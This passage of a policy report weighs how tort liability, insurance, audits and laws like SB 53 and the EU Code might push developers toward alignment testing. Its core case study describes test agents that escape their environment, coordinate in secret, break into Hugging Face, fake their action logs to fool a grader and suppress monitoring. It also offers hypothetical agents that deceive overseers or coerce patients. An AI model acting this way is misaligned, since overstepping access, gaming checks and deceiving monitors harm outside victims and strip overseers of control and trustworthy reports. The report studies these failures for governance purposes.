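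Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and people disagree about how well it worked. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their safeguards and pay lower premiums if those safeguards are good, and that this has raised standards across industry. But CSIS reports that a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers also arguably helped to finance the criminals.

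The sceptics seem to have the better case on alignment-relevant failures. Fire insurers could see whether a house was brick, and they had data from many past fires. Car crashes are frequent, mostly independent and individually affordable. But if an insurer asks a customer whether its AI agents deceive their overseers, neither of them can check the answer very well.

Abraham and Sharkey have since argued that fears about whether AI is insurable will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to grow, as one did for cyber risk. This is consistent with Abraham's earlier doubts, because insurers can pay claims reliably without making anybody safer. The argument also has little bearing on losses that no market could pay.

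### Punitive damages for warning signs

Weil's best-known proposal, made in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is for courts to make companies pay for those losses in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Otherwise, a company that could never pay for a disaster has too little to fear from being sued after one. Courts normally reserve punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either.

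Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and has trouble recruiting participants honestly. Instead of telling its supervisors, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate these patients. But a system willing to do this might do something far worse if it were more capable or had larger aims, and ordinary damages would not reflect that risk.

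In the earlier example of sabotaged oversight, the company could pay at most $500 million of a $10 billion loss. With a 0.1% chance of that loss each year, the expected value of the other $9.5 billion is $9.5 million a year, which the company doesn't bear. Suppose the same tendency also has a 5% chance each year of causing a $1 million injury that a court would certainly trace to the company. The punitive award for that injury would be $9.5 million divided by 5%, or $190 million, which the company could pay.

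Before this change, a round of testing that halved the chances of both the disaster and the small injury was worth $100,000 a year to the company, with $75,000 of that from the disaster and $25,000 from the small injury. The punitive award raises the total to $4.85 million, close to the testing's value to society.

A red team would then have a commercial reason to look for small harms that suggest a dangerous tendency, such as an agent that forges an approval or misleads a patient to finish its task. At the moment, finding such a harm saves a developer little more than the compensation it might have to pay. The proposal would not increase what companies owe for some embarrassing failures. Air Canada, for example, would have owed nothing extra for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares, because misstating a refund rule does not suggest a risk of catastrophe.

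The main objection is that a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury put the chance at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall to $19 million. At 1%, it would be $1.9 billion, which the company couldn't pay. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by at least this much.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 190 times the compensation. Courts can sometimes also consider harm that might have happened, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a hypothetical disaster are outside it.

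Developers might also remove the warning signs without removing the danger, for example by training a model not to lie to patients but leaving it willing to lie to engineers. Weil would address this by reserving the largest awards for harms whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right principle, but someone would have to show the court that the two harms share a cause, and how to show that is an unsolved research problem for many AI failures.

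### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, who share its profits and losses. On 22 September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed one for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the AI insurance company AIUC, and Trout disclosed a research fellowship there in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), so a larger role for insurers could benefit all three.

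Advocates of a mutual insurer argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped for frontier AI, and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation into what went wrong. Megan Garcia's suit over Character.AI ended this way. A mutual would enforce standards, have its members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Private insurers wouldn't cover American reactors on their own, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Reddy describes the system on a personal blog. Each operator buys as much private cover as it can from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that employs its own safety engineers. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute. The operators also formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, partly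 because they realised a rival's negligence could cost them money.

The timing suggests that insurance was only part of the reason the industry set up the institute. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, but the industry didn't set it up until 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. American Nuclear Insurers is also a pool of ordinary insurers rather than a mutual. The industry has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, but it mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, whereas the AI proposal is most needed for harm to strangers.

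A mutual could still change which tests are worth buying. Suppose six developers like the company in the sabotage example each pledge up to $500 million. A court that held one of them liable could then collect up to $3 billion. A $100,000 round of tests that halved the chance of sabotage at one developer would be worth $75,000 a year to that developer alone, but $450,000 a year to the group.

The mutual would pay its red team to look for dangerous tendencies in all its members' models, including those no customer had noticed. The team could give the same concealed task to agents from six companies and check whether a monitor that catches one of them misses the others. A single developer has little reason to pay for tests of its rivals' models, and the rivals have good reasons to refuse such tests.

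Sharing losses also makes each member less careful. A developer would pay all of a $500 million loss alone, but only about $83 million if six members split it equally. The mutual needs inspections to make up for this, and members would have to let competitors' experts see their failures. Nuclear plants rarely compete for customers the way AI developers do, and rivals that set their own standards might set them low or use them to keep newcomers out.

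The hardest question is why the largest developers would join a mutual. According to *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, frontier labs are big enough to do mostly without outside insurance, and they know much more about their risks than any underwriter. A mutual helps close that knowledge gap, since its inspectors could come from other labs, but it doesn't give labs that need little insurance a reason to join. A law could give them one. A proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies share liability for certain harms, which would give them a reason to monitor one another and perhaps to form a mutual voluntarily, as many large American law firms have done.

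Even then, six or so members would be a very small pool, and several could suffer the same failure at once because they train their models in similar ways. CSIS reports an estimate by AIUC and its co-authors, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that an AI version of the nuclear scheme might have $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. A severe AI disaster could cost far more. The Price-Anderson Act deals with the same problem by capping the nuclear industry's liability and leaving Congress to decide what to do about losses above the cap, so even nuclear operators don't face the full cost of the worst accident.

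AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes getting more coverage from investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Developers whose tests went badly would presumably have to pay higher interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also lists such bonds, a mutual insurer owned by developers, and government support among the measures that might cover a loss of control over AI.

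### Making insurers price imaginary disasters

Because insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, a government can make them work through hypothetical ones. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) takes this idea from terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. In its yearly data collection, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost.

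In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia, and malware hits a large cloud provider at about the same time. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within 168 hours. Each insurer estimates its total losses, then works out how much it and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers must take part. Estimated losses passed $240 billion in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants.

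Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. The Treasury might, for example, describe a coding agent that plants the same hidden flaw in the software of 5,000 companies. To estimate the cost, insurers would need to know how long the flaw could stay hidden, how many of their customers used the agent, and whether switching the agent off would stop the damage. A red team would be paid to find out how far a failure spreads and how quickly anybody notices it, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

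Carpenter and colleagues discuss the objection that AI disasters may be too varied and large for this method, since one could set off others around the world. They reply that a bioweapon or a cyberattack does much the same damage whether or not AI is involved, so insurers already have relevant experience. They add that people thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. At that price, the experiment seems worth trying, though it might need its own law. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that the terrorism programme wasn't designed for cyber risk and that most companies' cyber incidents probably don't count as terrorism.

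A more basic limitation is that the Treasury's question covers the cost of a disaster but not its likelihood, and deciding whether to buy a test requires both. The sabotage test in the earlier example, worth $5 million a year to society, would be worth only $5,000 if the chance of the disaster were one in a million. Red teams could narrow the range of likelihood estimates a little by measuring how often a model takes each step towards the disaster, but only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere.

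The insurers' incentives would be different too. Terrorism insurers have reason to estimate losses carefully because they would have to pay part of them, whereas an insurer that has excluded AI from its policies would be estimating losses it never expects to pay.

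## The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. The incident was fairly close to the accident Trout imagined, in which a model commits major cybercrimes during testing. California sued OpenAI four months later.

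### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards off to see what the models could do at full strength. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents rarely gave up on them.

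OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some of them found a way to leave one another messages. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

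The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. Many had already worked out their flag by a shortcut, but they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. Hugging Face thought they were after the answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

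This was an alignment-relevant failure, though a rather mundane one. The agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized," but then gave more weight to its goal. Some tried to mislead an overseer about what they were doing. In about 7% of the agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agent had faked part of the record of its actions. The fakes they found were small trials, and wherever agents explained themselves, their stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not a person.

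According to the technical report OpenAI published alongside its August account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing models and data were unaffected. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

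### What OpenAI could have noticed

The technical report gives a chronology that is now central to the legal argument.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving one another notes | Nothing recorded |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
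| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service, and staff found that an intruder had taken control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing yet |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | Connected them to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen agents using it in May. ExploitGym measured hacking skill, but evidence of a different problem appeared in OpenAI's records for weeks, and apparently nobody connected it.

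METR's investigation also left gaps. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' actions and reasoning. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and California is now suing over both.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues were pleased with their access and stood by their conclusions, but they disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

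### California's case

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI failed to use adequate safeguards when testing models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. The second is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community or a large number of people share. California argues that the tests endangered almost anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

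Neither claim requires Hugging Face to sue, and the state isn't seeking compensation on the company's behalf. This matters for the incentive argument because the victims were strangers, not customers. The California Attorney General comes close to the same argument in objecting that outsiders should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI knew that its models could hack and sometimes behaved destructively or deceptively to finish a task. It removed protections it applies to its public products and put the models in an environment with flaws they could exploit. Then it ignored or missed signs that they had already got out.

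The last step looks the strongest, given the alert on 27 June and the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI has a better answer on the environment. The agents used previously unknown flaws, and after OpenAI closed one route in early July, they found another. OpenAI could say that it expected agents to try to escape but could not have foreseen how. A court might not be persuaded, since a hacking test is supposed to measure whether agents can find unknown flaws.

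The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI's own monitoring detected the break-in. The California Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its monitoring alerted it on 19 July and it contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, so in either version OpenAI found out after the attack was over.

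California says this wasn't an isolated incident. According to the allegations in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

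The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and end the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each customer misled about safety, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. A judge might also tell OpenAI how to contain and monitor its tests, which could be expensive even if the penalty were small.

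The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quoted OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. His complaint has some merit, since Claude models also broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and the UK AI Security Institute found similar tendencies in several companies' models. Bonta already had an agreement with OpenAI connected to its conversion into a for-profit company, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. That may be one reason he started with OpenAI.

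But the other developers have been sued as well. Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had prepared a complaint under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It is also risky for OpenAI to argue in its defence that every lab has the problem, because a danger the whole industry has noticed is easier to foresee.

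### Test results as evidence

In the invented example of the pharmacy chatbot, the company's legal position was worst when it had found a fault, left it in place and then lost control of the report. OpenAI's record contains some evidence of care. The company investigated the June alert, shut down the compromised service within a day of the outage and reported the first flaw to the software's maker. But the same documents show that staff had traced the alert to misbehaving agents and let the agents continue.

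OpenAI says in the technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That should reassure customers, but it may prove especially awkward for OpenAI, because a plaintiff can ask why nobody left that detection on during the riskiest tests. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block a model's actions, since they would hide what the model can do, but monitoring that only alerts staff wouldn't have affected the results. The Raines make a similar allegation about the software that flagged their son's messages.

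Bonta's suit also cites two later findings, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and in November it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Although these findings can't show what OpenAI knew in July, they can support the claim that the danger continues, which matters because the state is asking for an order about future conduct.

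The state's figure of about 700 attacking agents matches the one in METR's report, which exists only because OpenAI let the investigators in, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that OpenAI published too much. But withholding information also carries legal risk, since the gap between 80 incidents and 27 disclosures has become part of the case against the company.

The suit also suggests how the law might apply to an AI that misleads its overseers. California says that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", and that the company's public assurances were therefore misleading. If a court accepts this, a developer that advertises close supervision will have a legal reason to find out whether its models can evade it, though it could also reduce the risk by making fewer such claims.

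### Washington turns to liability

The federal government moved in the same direction in October, at least in its public statements. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the government's new AI task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for delay.

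Existing law may not be adequate for cases like this. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on hacking depends on whether somebody *knowingly* hacked a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Few civil precedents address how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models so that they don't contribute to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

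That last question mostly doesn't arise in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI built the main model, set the task and ran the agents. It would be much harder to answer if a bank's agent broke into a supplier's network while looking for a missing invoice. Suppose a test would have cost $60,000 and reduced the expected damages by $100,000. If either the model's developer or the bank had to pay all the damages, it would buy the test. If a court would split the damages equally, the test would save each of them only $50,000, so neither would buy it alone. They could agree to share the cost, but first they would need some idea of how a court would divide the blame.

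Insurers have the same question. In September, Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026) covered OpenAI's disclosure that its models cheat and hide their mistakes. The trade magazine said this added "fresh urgency" to the question of who pays when an AI system misbehaves. The insurance press is now covering an alignment finding, but that doesn't show that any insurer has begun to ask for alignment tests. Insurers could just as easily respond with another exclusion.

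### What has changed since July

OpenAI says it has isolated the research model's weights, delayed some of its largest training runs and improved the monitors that read its models' reasoning. It used those monitors to search old training records for similar behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also promised a technical report, and the company published one a month later. METR confirms that outsiders saw about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. Anthropic greatly widened its search for similar incidents.

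Other changes are still only promised, or have results that outsiders can't yet see. OpenAI's August plan includes more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, regular automated security testing and alignment audits. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on the day of the lawsuit that four outside evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing. The outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under a White House accord are also still to come.

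California's suit can't have caused the changes that OpenAI had made by August. OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation on 29 July, five days before fifteen states demanded answers in a letter announced in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). By then other AI executives were already calling for details. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The planned sale gave it another reason to look careful. Publicity probably had an effect sooner than the law did, as it did after the flattering ChatGPT update. But OpenAI's agents had just taken over one of its own research clusters, so the company would have known something was wrong even without press coverage.

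### Break-ins and cover-ups

On an optimistic reading, companies will now fund alignment testing because of brand risk and liability. An agent that exceeds its authority can lead to a state lawsuit, several investigations and months of bad press, so a test that catches this behaviour is now easier to justify to a finance department.

But Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, and it noticed the intrusion. In another invented example, a developer faces two possible faults, each with a 2% chance of happening this year and each costing $50 million in penalties and lost business if exposed. Agents might break into other companies' systems, with a 90% chance that somebody traces the attack to the developer, or they might do poor work on a safety project and cover it up, with a 1% chance of exposure. Testing for either fault halves the chance that it happens, which is worth $450,000 to the developer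 for break-ins and $5,000 for cover-ups. If each test costs $100,000, the risk of penalties and lost business justifies only the test for break-ins.

The gap could narrow if people investigating visible failures also find hidden ones. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the test environment had both become more common during one training run. Customers would not have noticed either change. If searches like this raised the chance of exposing a cover-up to 25%, the test for it would be worth $125,000 and the developer would buy it.

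That depends on the records being complete and accurate, but the July agents were working on ways to fake theirs. It also depends on developers keeping the records once they know a state can subpoena them. A search directed by lawyers might stay confidential, as Workday's bias tests did.

The suit could also discourage some useful testing, because the attack happened during a test. OpenAI had turned safeguards off to learn how dangerous its models were. A developer that fears a similar lawsuit could build stronger containment or run fewer tests of that kind, and running fewer tests is cheaper. A court order that specified how to contain and monitor such tests would make it harder for OpenAI to cut back on tests instead of making them safer, but it would not bind other developers.

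## Required tests, outside auditors and rewards for finding flaws

A court order against OpenAI would bind only that company, and only after its agents had done the damage, whereas legislators can tell every large developer in advance which dangers to look for. The European Union and California both tell developers to look for the danger of AI escaping their control, but the EU asks for tests, while California mostly asks for descriptions.

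### The EU Code and SB 53

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice showing how to meet those duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A developer can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it still has to comply with the Act, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't.

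Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Insulting a customer is not among them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers who want to comply, repeats the Code's definition of loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The template also has developers consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and the tendencies it lists include collusion with other AI systems, hallucination and bias.

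California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as requiring disclosure instead of limiting what models can do. The table compares what the Code and SB 53 require of a large developer.

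| | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Must evaluate the model for loss of control, with tests the developer chooses | Prescribes no test |
| Description | A safety framework, and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office | A public framework, and public summaries of risk assessments |
| Incidents | Must report serious ones within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Must report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
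| Use inside the company | Part of the overall risk assessment | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk, sent to a state office |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Must disclose how far they were involved |

SB 53 comes unusually close to describing an AI that misleads its overseers. Its critical incidents include a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The developer has to report this only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A coding agent that edits a log to hide that a test was switched off probably wouldn't meet the second condition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to judge. They may meet the first condition, because their test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, but they may not meet the second,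 because the faked records that investigators found were only small trials.

Even a modest penalty could change which tests a company buys. In the invented example of sabotaged oversight, a round of testing cost $100,000 and was worth $75,000 to the company. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. If the framework promised the sabotage test, a 2.5% chance of paying the full penalty for skipping it would make the test worth another $25,000 to the company, enough to cover its cost.

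But the developer writes the framework, so if it expects the state to enforce every promise, it has a reason to promise less or to write promises so vague that nobody could prove it broke them.

The EU Code leaves less room for this, because a signatory can't drop loss of control from its list of risks, but the signatory can still choose its own tests and danger thresholds. In METR's template, the sample threshold for cyberattacks is reached when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe such thresholds and that developers should feel free to adopt others. METR also says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could presumably comply with the Code by copying most of the template and still run an unsafe programme.

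A developer could also satisfy the list with an easy test. For example, it could tell an agent to sabotage a project, make little effort to help it succeed, and report a low success rate under "loss of control". A precise legal requirement might not prevent this, because in the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, instructions that named a danger in more detail sometimes made attacks less successful. The template calls for the best available methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and for open-ended testing to find surprises. Those are good requirements, but a regulator needs people skilled enough to judge whether a developer has met them.

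SB 53 has a different weakness. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a company that never looks for deception has nothing to report. The pharmacy chain that was legally safer not testing its chatbot was in a similar position. California partly counters this by requiring large developers to describe how they manage the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" when they use their own models. A company would find it awkward to publish that description without any tests to support it.

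### How well the California law is working

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviewed California's SB 53 a year after it passed. The title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state before SB 53 became law. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check what they say.

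The Carnegie report views California's framework more favorably than the current system for checking it. It says the state still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so they may have the same gaps in checking, if any exist. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise found the same few measures recurring in American and foreign legislation, including a published safety framework, often with redactions.

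*Trust but Verify* is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53. It doesn't measure whether the law has changed which tests developers run, the effect most relevant to this report. One of its thirteen authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, so both know the subject well but are also closely involved in it.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, warned that without strong outside verification the state might act only in "fairly egregious" cases. California later sued OpenAI over such a case, but it relied on laws much older than SB 53.

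### The White House Accord

The federal government has asked for outside verification, but only as a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, the heads of five AI companies and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of checking:

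- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The Accord's text includes "alignment", so it covers failures that the AI itself causes. The signatories also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed such incidents. The Accord is therefore another case where a failure was added to the list because it had happened and been publicised.

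*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The commitment sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet it by signing a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve, before the auditor had examined anything. The auditor could also be hired a month before the standards exist. The company might then reasonably ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would be judging its own work.

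The Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, though that doesn't make the example less plausible.

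Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would also protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." If a thorough alignment audit takes six months and a superficial one three weeks, and both satisfy the Accord, the thorough firm will struggle to find clients.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor may report honestly on the controls it examines but have no say in choosing them.

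### When the company picks its auditor

Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh report has a 40% chance of losing it the client, for an expected loss of $2 million. A soft report has a 2% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $20 million in lost reputation, for an expected loss of $400,000. Even an auditor that isn't corrupt may be swayed by this difference, for example by agreeing that a troubling result falls outside the scope.

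If someone other than the developer assigned the auditor and guaranteed it future work, the auditor would lose nothing by being honest, and even a small chance of exposure would discourage a soft report. Even if the developer still chose the auditor, the auditor would lose more from a soft report than from a harsh one if a second team repeated enough of the work to raise the chance of exposure above 10%.

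The best evidence that such changes work comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator. Some plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

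Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The researchers changed everything at once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the assignment, the pooled fees or the repeat measurements mattered most. Mayhew and Pike's laboratory study of financial auditing, *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?* (2004), gives some separate evidence that the assignment mattered. People playing auditors compromised their independence less often when investors hired them than when managers did. The stakes were small, but the result is consistent with Gujarat's.

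The Gujarat plants also had a regulator that could punish them once it had accurate readings. The Accord has no such regulator, so an honest audit might inform the board but change nothing else.

Pooling fees would be easy to arrange for six companies. If each paid $5 million a year into a fund, an outside body would have $30 million to spend on auditors and could decide what they examine. The developer would then no longer control the scope of the audit, as it does under both the Accord and SB 53. Finding suitable auditors would be harder. Few organisations can test a frontier model for deception, and many of their staff have worked at the companies concerned. Choosing auditors at random could also mean that a firm skilled in password security has to judge whether a model hides sabotage.

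Mandatory auditor rotation seems to be the weakest of the usual remedies. EU law generally requires listed companies to change their financial auditor after ten years, so that the two don't become too close. But the company still picks the replacement, and the new auditor has to start from scratch. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would lose much of what its auditor had learned, and would gain little if the next auditor also hopes to be rehired.

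Publishing the reports would be cheaper. Desai wants them to state their scope, limits and main findings. A deployer would learn more from a line reading "loss of control: not examined" than from most certificates. The best objection is that publication could lead lawyers to weaken the reports. In the interviews with cybersecurity investigators, lawyers had softened or suppressed reports that might reach a plaintiff. A partial answer is to publish the scope and overall conclusion and give the details only to a regulator. The lawyers would then have less to fear, but customers would again have to take much on trust.

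### Rechecking an alignment audit

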